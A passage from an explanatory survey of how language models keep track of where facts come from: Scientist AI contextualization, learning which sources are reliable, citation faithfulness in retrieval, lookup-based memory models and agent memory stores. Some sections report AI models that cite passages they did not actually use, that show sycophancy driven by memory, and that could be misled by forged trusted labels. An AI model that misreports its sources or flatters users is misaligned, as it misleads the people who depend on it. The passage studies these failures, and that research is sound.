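To explain the report well, the model must estimate whether the bridge opened in 1931 and how the Gazette behaves when a date is right or wrong. The Explainer can also propose other causes, such as the blogger copying the Gazette or the forum user swapping two digits.

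These explanations can change the answer considerably. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1913, both years are equally likely before anyone reads the documents, and a mistaken source always gives the other year. The Gazette is right 90 per cent of the time, the blogger 80 and the forum user 70. If all three found the date independently, the odds of 1931 are 9 × 4 × 3/7, or about 15 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If the blogger copied the Gazette, the blog post adds no evidence, so the odds fall to 9 × 3/7, or about 4 to 1, and the probability to 79 per cent.

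A user could then enter "The Velm bridge opened in 1931" to get the probability that it did, or "The council's website gives 1931" to find out whether the website is likely to say so. An ordinary language model tends to mix up what is true with what a source is likely to say, because it learns to continue text written by people, which contains both truths and errors.

Bengio and colleagues care about this mainly for safety reasons. A model that imitates human writing may also pick up human goals, such as avoiding harm to itself. In the second form, the model treats a sentence that expresses a goal as evidence about the person who wrote it, and has no reason to adopt the goal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that this training would not push the model towards telling users what they want to hear.

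The proposal would help with provenance only indirectly. Because every claim carries its source, the model would practise linking the two, and the system could show the latent statements it used to reach an answer. But the model might predict with high probability that the Gazette gave 1931 based on what the paper usually prints, without having trained on the report itself.

#### What is still an argument

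The results that Bengio and colleagues prove depend on assumptions about training. For example, they assume that with enough computing power the model's probabilities approach those that Bayes' rule gives for its data and starting beliefs. The model will then rarely be confident where Bayes' rule doesn't justify confidence. Its probabilities could still be wrong, since the data may be poor.

The contextualization proposal specifies what the method must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The work could take a lot of computing. In the metadata conditioning research, having a model write a topic of two or three words for each document took about 1,500 hours on graphics chips, roughly as much as pretraining the researchers' 1.6-billion-weight model. Separating every claim in a document from its source would surely take longer.

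Two further assumptions matter most. The first is that facts will usually explain the data better than a list of who said what, because a single fact can account for many people's statements. The second is that the model will understand the factual form as people intend it. Bengio and colleagues say developers should test both, and suggest using pairs of questions that differ only in form, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. In the bridge example, a tester could ask for the probability of "The bridge opened in 1931" and of "The Gazette reported that the bridge opened in 1931", then check that only the first probability falls when the model learns that the Gazette was careless.

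They also require the model's probabilities to be consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that the Predictor should give the same probability whether it answers directly or averages over possible explanations, since otherwise its answer would depend on how the question was divided up. The paper tests current leading models for this consistency. These models have had no Scientist AI training, so the test measures what ordinary training has achieved and does not evaluate the two forms of statement.

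### Whether models learn which sources to rely on

Scientist AI is supposed to give more weight to reliable sources. There is some evidence that ordinary training already produces a weak version of this. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested it with meaningless labels, so that the model could not draw on anything it already knew about real sources. (Two of these researchers later worked on *Fresh in Memory*, the study of training order described earlier.)

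They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random codes. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions and answers about the codes, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples defined the codes, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did.

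In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new codes, all of them correct, some with the first tag and some with the second. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but it later answered questions better about the people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. If this carries over to real text, and the Gazette's earlier reports agreed better with the rest of the training data than the forum's did, a new date from the Gazette would change a model's answers more than one from the forum.

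One possible cause is gradient alignment. The researchers found that the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag aligned more closely with the gradients of the related questions, so a training step on the definition should also help with the questions. They don't know exactly what produces this alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches and practically vanished when a batch held all the data, though the model also learned less overall in that case.

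The most important finding for provenance is that the model used the label without keeping a readable record of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations as it read a question, to identify which tag had come with the definition. The probes failed when definitions followed the standard order of tag, code and name, but succeeded when the code came before the tag. This fits the reversal curse, because the model learns to predict the tag from the code only when the code comes first. A model may therefore learn more from reliable sources and still be unable to report later which kind of source it learned from.

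Some of the results are hard to explain. When the researchers asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, though this didn't happen when they combined the two stages. The datasets were artificial, and the researchers say the effect still needs testing on the kind of data developers use.

### Deciding what is verified

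If a scheme marks some statements as facts, someone has to choose which ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that this choice is rarely needed, because contextualization treats a text as a claim by default. People who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that a particular person said it was. Scientific theories also count as claims, so the model need not treat the current consensus as fact.

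The default removes most of the problem, but the exceptions may be awkward. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. Somebody has to judge that the evidence for it is good enough, because it isn't a single measurement, a computer's output or a mathematical proof. Even a measurement usually reaches a developer in a file that someone else published, so it could reasonably be recorded as "the laboratory reported 9.8".

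A strict developer faces the opposite problem, since almost nothing in subjects such as local history would qualify as a fact. The model would then have few examples of the factual form and might start to read "the bridge opened in 1931" as "people generally say that the bridge opened in 1931". Bengio and colleagues reply that the required truth statements give the model practice in every subject where people make claims. They also expect the wrong meaning to fit the data badly, because it would clash with measurements, contradictions and everything else the model has to explain.

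This is plausible when sources disagree or other evidence bears on the question, but less so when a mistake has left no trace. If the Gazette misprinted the date and everyone copied it, nothing in the data shows that the generally accepted date is wrong. The best the model can do is remain unsure, and Bengio and colleagues ask only that it give the probability the available evidence supports.

### Wrong and forged labels

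A label that records who said something is safer than one that records whether it is true, but it can still be wrong. Someone could publish a false date on a page that looks like the Velm council's, and the training data would then attribute that date to the council.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest how much a false label could matter. In one version of their experiment, 95 per cent of the definitions with the good tag were true and 95 per cent of those with the bad tag were false. The model took in the false definitions with the good tag more than the true ones with the bad tag. So anyone who can put a trusted label on false text can more easily mislead a model that has learned to rely on that label. They also warn that a conspiracy theory might look reliable to a model simply because many documents repeat it and agree with one another.

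Mo and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could use DebugLM to train a model to give false tags, making an invented answer look well sourced. They recommend using the tags alongside other safeguards. Metadata conditioning has no protection against false labels, since anyone who writes the prompt can put any address at the top.

Bengio and colleagues expect rare mistakes in contextualization. They propose checking the data for suspicious records and having the system express more doubt, or decline to answer, when mistakes could be dangerous. That seems a reasonable way to handle accidents. They think an attacker would find it difficult to choose data that steers the model towards a particular result, but their analysis assumes that nobody has done so.

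### Labels that a model learns but does not use

A label can also have no effect on what a model learns. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them treat the claim as true. A model trained on "It is false that the bridge opened in 1913" might therefore later give 1913 as the date.

It isn't clear how far this extends beyond fine-tuning. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one reader asked whether a model would report as fact something that happened only in a novel. This is a good question because pretraining data includes a great deal of fiction.

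Even a label in the context may not be enough to make a model disregard an unreliable source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia, and a less reliable one from Reddit, and told them to ignore the unreliable source when they wrote a summary. Another model judged that the unreliable source had still influenced the summary in 57 to 87 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

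Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment shows that models don't always ignore labels. The tag in their experiment predicted whether a definition would help with other training examples, so using it could improve the model's predictions. A warning in front of a document may not help if the model can predict the rest of the document just as well without it.

Bengio and colleagues give a similar reply. In their design, the model can't skip the source, because it has to estimate whether each claim is true and then use that estimate to explain why someone made it. If the estimate doesn't help to explain the record, or conflicts with the model's other probabilities, the training loss goes up. Mayne and colleagues' result doesn't refute this, since it comes from a different kind of training, but it suggests that a developer can't get the same benefit just by writing "the Gazette reported that"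 in front of ordinary training text.

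## Models that look facts up instead of storing them in weights

A developer can keep facts outside the weights, in a store that the model searches when it answers. Each entry can include its source. But that source shows where an answer came from only if the model took the answer from the store, which ordinary retrieval doesn't guarantee.

The usual design adds retrieval to a trained model. A program splits a document collection into passages of perhaps 100 words, finds the few that best match the question, numbers them and puts them in the model's context. The model answers and writes a passage number after each statement. The program records which document each passage came from, so it can replace the number with the document's title and address. This works well when the search is good, as the previous comparison of internal and external citation showed.

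### Earlier models with a text store

Some researchers have built the store into the model's predictions. The nearest-neighbour model kNN-LM (2020) records the model's internal state at every position in a text collection, along with the token that came next. When the model writes, a program finds the recorded states closest to the current one and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

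p(token) = λ p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) p_model(token)

Suppose λ is 0.25, the neighbours give "1931" a probability of 0.9, and the weights give it 0.4. The combined probability is 0.525, of which 0.225 comes from the store and 0.3 from the weights. The system can list the documents its neighbours came from, but those documents supplied less than half of the probability.

RETRO (2022) fetches passages from a collection of trillions of tokens, both during and after training, and processes them through extra attention layers. *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer) uses the term "nonparametric" for models that reuse their training data as a searchable store. SILO (2023) applied the idea to copyright by training the weights on public-domain and permissively licensed text and keeping copyrighted text in the store, where it could be deleted if the owner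 objected.

In all these designs, training still puts facts into the weights, so a model with a store may answer from its weights and cite the store anyway.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the retrieved document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model takes an answer from its weights and then looks for a passage that seems to match.

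Models that look facts up can still cite sources that don't support their claims. *Cited but Unused* mentions a 2023 study in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines. The models in the paper did better on a narrower test. When the four larger models took a number or date from the passages, 86 to 99.5 per cent of the claims cited a passage that contained that number or date.

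To test faithfulness, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if they had added the phrase to a random document, and 57 per cent of the time if they had added it to a relevant document that the first answer had not cited.

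Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the phrase, which the original lacked. The control matters most for documents that the first answer already cited for another statement. The new answer cited such a document somewhere 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the phrase and 100 per cent of the time without it, so the phrase did not make those citations more frequent. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the added words caused the whole effect. The model moved its citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set about web pages.

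In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

This shows that a citation can follow the wording of a passage, but I don't think it shows that the answer came from the weights. The Ledger article stayed in the context throughout and may have supplied the name both times. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains the words, so citing it is somewhat reasonable for a model told to answer from the passages.

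They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for answers, rewarding correct ones. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. None of the rewards depended on whether the cited passage had led the model to make the statement.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a simple question with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite. An early step seems to check whether the document and the question name the same thing. With "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" in the document, for example, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as something the document mentions, and this mark strongly affects whether it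 cites. Its internal state at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected.

Making the components they had identified 20 per cent stronger restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. So the model may compute whether to cite and what to answer partly in parallel. But the evidence comes from one small model and very simple questions, and a longer answer might involve other steps.

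### Removing a passage or changing it

ContextCite removes a passage to test whether the model used it. As the opening section showed, this test can miss a source the model used, because the same fact may also be in another passage or in the weights.

Replacing the date in every passage can show whether a model took its answer from the passages or from its weights. *Cited but Unused* used this test. Of the claims the test could decide, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent came from the weights, depending on the model. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, above a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

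The paper then used these results to judge other methods, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Comparing the model's predictions at the date itself with and without any context worked better, averaging 0.79.

But a model that could answer from memory did not always do so. For 220 of the claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passage. The signal mostly detects what the model could answer from memory, and at most 45 per cent of the claims it flagged came from memory.

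The replacement test also has a weakness, which is that its result depends on how far the date is moved. Moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 per cent. The test also creates a conflict between the passage and the weights, which is rare in ordinary retrieval. When both agree on 1931, there may be no single answer to which of them the model used. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models facing a conflict rely on memory for facts they are confident about and on the context for less familiar ones. Citations are therefore probably least faithful for well-known facts, although readers also need them least there.

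### Limited Memory Language Models

A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the fact out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a way to do this, in which models learn during pretraining to look facts up in a database.

Each fact in the database consists of an entity, a relation and a value. To build the database, the researchers had GPT-4o mark such facts in a small set of documents and insert a lookup before each one. GPT-4o had the whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on later words, which a model writing from left to right would not yet have. The researchers therefore trained a second model briefly on these examples and discarded the 10% of lookups that it predicted least accurately. They then trained a third model on the remaining examples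 and used it to annotate the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced 54.6 million facts.

The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then becomes:

Napoleon was born on {look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

| Part of the training text | What it is | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original text | Yes |
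| Look up: Napoleon, Birth Date | Query to the database | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Value returned by the database | No |
| End of lookup | Closing marker | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original text | Yes |

The training loss is the usual one with a switch, m_t, for each token:

L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The switch is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. In ordinary training, the model has to predict the date right after "Napoleon was born on", and each correction stores the date more firmly in the weights. In this version, the date first appears in the returned value, where a wrong prediction isn't penalized. Mistakes are penalized when the date appears again, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup. The training therefore teaches the model to look up the right fact and use the result.

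The trained model writes its answer normally until it produces a lookup. A program compares the query with the database by meaning, so "Napoleon, Birthday" can find "Napoleon, Birth Date". The program then inserts the matching value, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough, and the model continues.

#### Accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same Wikipedia text, with and without lookups. The table gives the models' scores in per cent on three tests: the share of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, completing factual sentences, and answering questions about obscure subjects.

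| Model | Biographies | Factual sentences | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382 million weights, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The small model nearly matches one with 18 times as many weights on two tests and beats it on the third. However, the researchers helped it by raising the probability of lookups in the biography test and forcing a lookup at the blank in the factual sentences. A score of 31.9 also means that about two-thirds of the facts in the biographies lacked support.

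They also compared a lookup model with a GPT-2 model of similar size that received four retrieved Wikipedia passages. The lookup model did better on biographies and obscure subjects, but the GPT-2 model scored much higher on factual sentences (75.8 against 58.7 per cent), probably because those sentences also came from Wikipedia.

The third row matters most for provenance because it shows that the model still completed 38.5 per cent of the factual sentences with the database off. The model therefore either had some of the facts in its weights or could guess them, so a correct answer from such a model does not prove that it looked the fact up. The log of the model's queries and the results returned would be safer evidence.

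General language ability didn't seem to suffer. The models averaged 37.8 per cent on five tests, compared with 37.7 for ordinary training. But guessing would average 30.7, and models this small score so close to that level that a difference would be hard to detect.

#### Forgetting and editing

A developer can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the set of invented authors also used in the DebugLM tests, by deleting the entries for 5 per cent of the data. The benchmark uses a statistical test to compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between them. Deleting the entries gave a p-value of 0.31 and did not reduce the model's other abilities. NPO, a leading method that changes the weights instead, also passed, with 0.14, but it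 lowered the model's score for other abilities from 0.60 to 0.45.

These were favourable conditions, because the researchers assumed the database contained every fact about the authors. In a database built from the web, the bridge's date might appear under "Opening Date", "Inauguration" and "Year Completed". Since the search matches by meaning, the model could still find the date under another entry after one was deleted.

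To test editing, they changed facts in the database and asked questions that required looking up several facts in sequence. The model answered 69.6 per cent correctly, compared with 61.8 per cent for the best earlier method they list. They used the benchmark's own error-free facts as the database and had trained the model on other questions from the same benchmark. They describe the result as an upper bound.

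### What a lookup log records

After the model answers a question about the Velm bridge, the log might show that it looked up "Velm bridge, Opening Date" and retrieved 1931. This identifies the entry, which can't be done from the weights, but not the document the entry came from. Zhao and colleagues describe entries with only an entity, a relation and a value, so if the annotating model took the date once from the newspaper report and once from the blog post, the two entries would look the same.

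Adding the source should be cheap, since the annotating model reads one document at a time and the program could save that document's name with each fact. The entries for the bridge might then look like this:

| Entity and relation | Value | Found in | That document's own source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velm bridge, Opening Date | 1931 | Newspaper report | Not stated |
| Velm bridge, Opening Date | 1931 | Blog post | Newspaper report |
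| Velm bridge, Opening Date | 1913 | Forum post | Not stated |

The last column would keep a reader from counting the blog post as independent evidence, although many documents don't cite their sources. All three entries match the query equally well, a problem that isn't visible in the simpler database. The developer needs a rule for choosing among them, or the system has to return all three and let the model report the disagreement. Because a language model extracted the facts, someone may still have to check an entry against its document.

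A database makes it easy to test what caused an answer. The developer can change 1931 to 1950 in the database and ask the question again, which takes seconds and doesn't require retraining the model.

### The case for requiring evidence

*The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models* (2026), a position paper at the ICML machine learning conference, argues that developers should stop relying on a model's weights to show where a fact came from, because models increasingly train on text written by other models. If a model learned a fact about a bridge from a blog post that another model wrote, even a perfect method for tracing training data would lead only to that other model's output.

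The paper proposes that, in factual settings, a system should state each factual claim only if it can name accessible evidence that entails that claim, and should otherwise abstain. One part of the system would write the text and a separate part would decide which claims may appear, which the paper calls a separation of powers. The paper also proposes the Parametric Leakage Ratio, which measures how much a system states without such evidence. The aim is to prevent systems whose claims nobody can verify from being certified as safe in fields such as healthcare.

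I think the paper is right about the weights, and its argument holds without synthetic text, because ordinary training on human writing already loses the link between a fact and its source. Synthetic text makes this worse because identifying the source document no longer leads to a person or an observation.

However, the rule only requires that a source support the answer, not that the answer came from it. A model could take 1931 from its weights, search for a document that agrees, find the newspaper report and pass the check. A source found this way is enough to check the date, but not to correct the model or credit authors.

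An automatic check of whether a citation supports a claim may also fail. *Cited but Unused* tested a standard program that judges whether one text supports another. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, the passage it cited never contained its answer, because the researchers had replaced that value. The program still gave these claims a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims the model had taken from the passages (0.21). Filtering claims with this program would have let through many that their citations contradicted. A stricter check that looks for the exact date would catch these claims but reject fair paraphrases.

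### What the rule would cost

The first drawback is that models refuse to answer some questions. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer only from five retrieved passages and to reply "I don't know" if these were not enough. The models declined to answer 15 to 52 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and question set. Some refusals must have been right because the search had missed the answer. Others may have occurred because three of the models had learned to search again when they lacked information and could not do so here. The figures therefore don't show how many good answers the rule prevented, but they suggest that users would notice a strict rule.

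Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Under the scoring rule described earlier, with a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 75 per cent sure. The proposed rule makes it refuse even when it is 99 per cent sure if it has no document to cite. That would mostly be a nuisance in a pub quiz, but it may be sensible for a drug dose, where a confident model can still be wrong and a doctor needs something to check.

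The database may also lack the fact a model looks up. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups by hand and found that this happened in 10 per cent of them. Another 64 per cent matched exactly, and most of the remaining failures came from questions with too little context or from ambiguous names. They point out that a failed lookup can at least be detected, whereas an ordinary model would fall back on its weights without any sign. But their models were not trained in what to do after "unknown" and carried on writing. To follow the position paper's rule, a developer would have to make the model stop there or write that it has no source.

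The database also requires more computation. Training with lookups took about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, and building the database took another 1.5 times, for a total of roughly 3.2 times. The finished model needed 21 milliseconds per token instead of 9.5, though the researchers had not tried to make it faster.

The hardest limit is that much of what a model knows isn't a list of facts. An entry with an entity, a relation and a value can hold "The Velm bridge opened in 1931", but not an explanation of why towns built so many bridges in those years, or the ability to recognise a weak argument or write a clear letter. Zhao and colleagues say that extending their method beyond facts about entities is still an open problem. They considered storing knowledge as questions and answers, but worry that the annotating model would invent some of them.

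Even a plain factual claim may not appear in any single entry. For example, one document may give the bridge's date and another the date of the town's railway, while neither states that the bridge is older. A reasonable version of the rule would accept the two documents together as evidence, but the checking program would then have to verify the inference as well as match the text. General statements such as "most bridges of that period were steel" need still more documents, and it isn't obvious how many would be enough.

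A developer could apply the rule only where a discrete fact matters, such as a name, date, dose or quotation, and rely on the weights for the rest. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support for a partial approach. They moved only some of the facts into the database, starting with those where a lookup helped most. Moving half of them raised the biography score from 10.1 to 26.1 per cent, and moving all of them raised it to 30.6 per cent.

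## Agent memories that keep each fact linked to its source

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, often across separate conversations. The model's weights normally stay the same between conversations and its context doesn't carry over, so developers add an agent memory, a store outside the weights that holds facts from earlier conversations and documents. Like the database in the previous section, this store can keep the source of each fact. That is harder here because an agent's memory changes all the time, and each change can break the link between a fact and its source.

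### How a fact loses its source

Suppose a user writes, "I think the Velm bridge opened in 1931. I read it on a blog." The assistant replies that a forum post gives 1913. A typical memory system processes this exchange in several steps and can lose the source of either date at any of them.

| Step | What the system does | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Chooses which messages to process | The assistant's reply, if it reads only the user's messages |
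| Extraction | Has a model write short factual statements | "I think" and the blog |
| Merging | Combines statements that seem to match | Which source gave which detail |
| Updating | Replaces an old statement with a newer one | The old statement and the reason for the change |
| Retrieval | Puts a few matching statements in the context | Any source or date stored separately from the statement |

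The context may end up containing only "The Velm bridge opened in 1931", with no sign that it came from a user who half-remembered it from a blog. Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, gives a medical example. An agent retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy", which a model derived from a hospital record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into a chat. A clinician would want to know which of these the claim came from, but the sentence doesn't show it.

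An agent's memory system needs to keep a list of sources for each fact and update that list whenever it merges or replaces entries. The previous section suggested saving one source per fact for a fixed database, but here a model may draw one statement from several messages. Because the statement's wording matches none of them, searching for its text won't reliably find them later. The system may also decide that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person and combine facts from different documents.

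### The case for keeping the original event

In their position paper, Pink and colleagues argue that agents working over long periods need something like human episodic memory. Such an agent would learn from single events, store each event separately from similar ones, keep it for a long time and reason about it explicitly. Pink and colleagues argue that agents need all of these abilities together, while existing methods each provide some of them.

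Keeping the event also has a practical benefit, because a model that extracts facts has to choose what to store before anyone has asked a question. If it stores the date of the Velm bridge and discards the blog's name, no later search of the extracted facts will recover the name. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) makes this argument for treating extracted facts as an index to the original messages instead of a replacement for them.

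### Three designs

Eywa, the system Joshi describes, saves each message unaltered, with its speaker and time. A simple program then marks details such as dates, names, amounts and web addresses. After that, a language model proposes facts, and the system checks each one against the saved text. The fact's wording must overlap with the source, its exact values must match, its subject must appear in the source or among the known names, and it must keep any negation or uncertainty. If the model changed 1931 to 1932, the check on exact values should catch the error. Each accepted fact stays linked to the message it came from.

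In an audit of 143 samples, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the source didn't support the wording or the model had invented a value. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to check, so the system depends on the looser tests for those. Joshi also points out that a link shows only that the source supports the fact. If the user was wrong or joking, Eywa will store the error with a link to its source.

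Hindsight concentrates on what kind of statement each memory is. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, divide the store into four parts, which they call networks:

- **World** holds facts about the outside world, such as where someone works.
- **Experience** holds what the agent itself did, such as recommending a park.
- **Opinion** holds the agent's judgments, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1.
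- **Observation** holds summaries of people and things that the system writes from the stored facts.

This separation prevents the agent from later mistaking its own opinion for something it was told, but it doesn't separate what is true from what someone claimed. The system sorts statements by type, so it would probably file "The Velm bridge opened in 1931" under world facts even if the only evidence was the user's recollection. Extraction does record who said what, and it writes a short narrative of each exchange instead of isolated facts, which might still mention the blog. But the published memory format has no dedicated field for the source message or document. It has fields for when an event happened and when someone mentioned it, and a developer could put a link to the source in its general metadata.

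Zep keeps the original messages and documents, which it calls episodes, and builds a graph on top of them. People and things are points in the graph, and facts are the lines between them. Each fact has a list of every episode that stated, repeated or contradicted it. When Zep merges two entries for the same person, the new entry keeps the episodes from both. If a later document contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the fact and records when it stopped being true and which episode contradicted it.

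These links also let a developer filter memories by source. If only two of a fact's three sources are verified, the developer has to choose whether the fact counts, because the graph has the same shape whatever the fact is about. In Zep's example, an unverified report of an allergy should still stop a prescription, but a record of consent to an operation should count only if every source is verified.

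Deletion follows the links too. If a user deletes the blog post about the Velm bridge, the date remains as long as the newspaper report supports it. The date also remains if the user deletes the newspaper report instead, even though the blog post merely copied that report. The list of episodes starts when a document enters the system and doesn't show how the documents depend on one another. Zep also mentions that deletion doesn't rewrite summaries that other episodes still support, and that a fact already marked as invalid stays invalid. So if the forum post had caused the system to reject 1931, deleting the post would not restore that date.

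### What the developers' tests measured

The three systems' developers each report results on two common tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo consists of questions about ten very long conversations, and LongMemEval has 500 questions that test recall, updates and reasoning across sessions. Zep's figures come from its blog post *Sycophancy is a design choice*.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Who ran the tests |
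|---|---|---|---|
| Eywa | 90.2% | 88.2% | Joshi, its developer |
| Hindsight | 89.6% | 91.4% | Latimer and colleagues, from its developer Vectorize, *The Washington Post* and Virginia Tech |
| Zep | 94.7% | 90.2% | Zep |

The scores don't show which system is best because, as Joshi warns, published results use different models to extract facts, answer questions and judge the answers, and retrieve different amounts of text. Eywa's LoCoMo figure also leaves out 446 questions designed to mislead, and its LongMemEval figure measures what the paper calls "retrieval-sufficiency" accuracy. Comparisons within one study are more informative. Latimer and colleagues found that a model with 20 billion weights scored 39 per cent on LongMemEval with the whole history in its context and 83.6 per cent with Hindsight. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), an outside evaluation of memory systems, also treats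 Hindsight as a strong current example.

The more serious problem for provenance is that these scores measure only whether the answer is right, so a system could get full marks while attributing every fact to the wrong conversation. Outsiders can at least inspect individual cases in Eywa's published records, which include the retrieved text, the answer and the judge's decision for each question. These records help a developer determine whether the extracting model missed a fact, the search failed to find it, or the answering model had it in the context and still got the answer wrong.

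### The Velm bridge as a dated record

A fuller record would combine features of these designs. Suppose the user uploads the newspaper report and the blog post in January, and in June the council's archivist sends the original programme for the opening ceremony, which gives 1913. The record might look like this:

| Field | Original claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Velm bridge opened in 1931 | The Velm bridge opened in 1913 |
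| Source | Newspaper report (1956) and blog post (2011) | Ceremony programme (1913) |
| Source's own source | Not stated for the report; the blog post copied the report | Not stated |
| Who supplied it | The user | The council's archivist |
| Date learned | 12 January 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
| Date valid | At first "from 1931", now "never" | From 1913 |
| Later correction | Withdrawn on 3 June 2026 because of the programme | None |

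The date learned records when the agent received a claim, and the date valid records when the claim was true. The date learned explains why the agent answered 1931 in March, since the programme didn't arrive until June. The date valid has to distinguish a change from an error. If the council abolished the bridge's toll in 1970, the claim "the bridge charges a toll" was true until then, whereas the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 was never true. Software that automatically ended the 1931 claim's validity on 3 June 2026 would imply that the bridge's opening date had changed that day.

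An example from Zep shows how easily the two can be confused. It records that a user believes something false about isotopes, and marks this as valid for only one day because the assistant contradicted the belief in the same conversation. But the contradiction doesn't show that the user stopped believing it.

The system also has to notice when two claims conflict. *Eliminating Stale-Fact Errors for AI Agents over Evolving Knowledge* (2026) shows that similarity of meaning is a poor way to detect this. In a set of 98 pairs, contradictory statements were slightly more similar to the original on average (0.812) than restatements were (0.800), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. "Opened in 1931" and "opened in 1913", for example, would score as almost identical.

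The paper's system, MemStrata, instead splits each fact into a subject, a relation and a value. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata closes the old entry, stops retrieving it and records what replaced it. In the paper's own tests, which changed software settings and names, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15 to 40 per cent of the time when the model had to answer. MemStrata reduced this to about zero. The tests had only 20 to 30 cases each and used neatly structured sentences.

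The rule works for software because the latest setting is normally the current one, but it would be risky for history. If the forum post reached the agent after the newspaper report, MemStrata would replace 1931 with 1913 for that reason alone. The result would be right in this example, but for a bad reason, since a careless post with any other year would have had the same effect. For facts that don't change, a system should compare the sources before it replaces anything.

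### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

If a memory records that a claim came from the user, the model might treat it as a claim rather than an established fact. Sycophancy is harder to detect when the user's belief comes from an old conversation, because the user may ask a neutral question while the memory system retrieves their earlier opinion.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, measured this with a test called MIST in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, they had a model invent a mistaken belief that would lead to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user asserted the belief and an assistant politely corrected it.

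The researchers gave each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep. They then asked the original question with the retrieved memories in the context, or with the whole conversation there instead. The sycophancy rate is:

answers that switched to the user's wrong option / questions the model got right with no context

The table shows the rates on the moral dilemmas.

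| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
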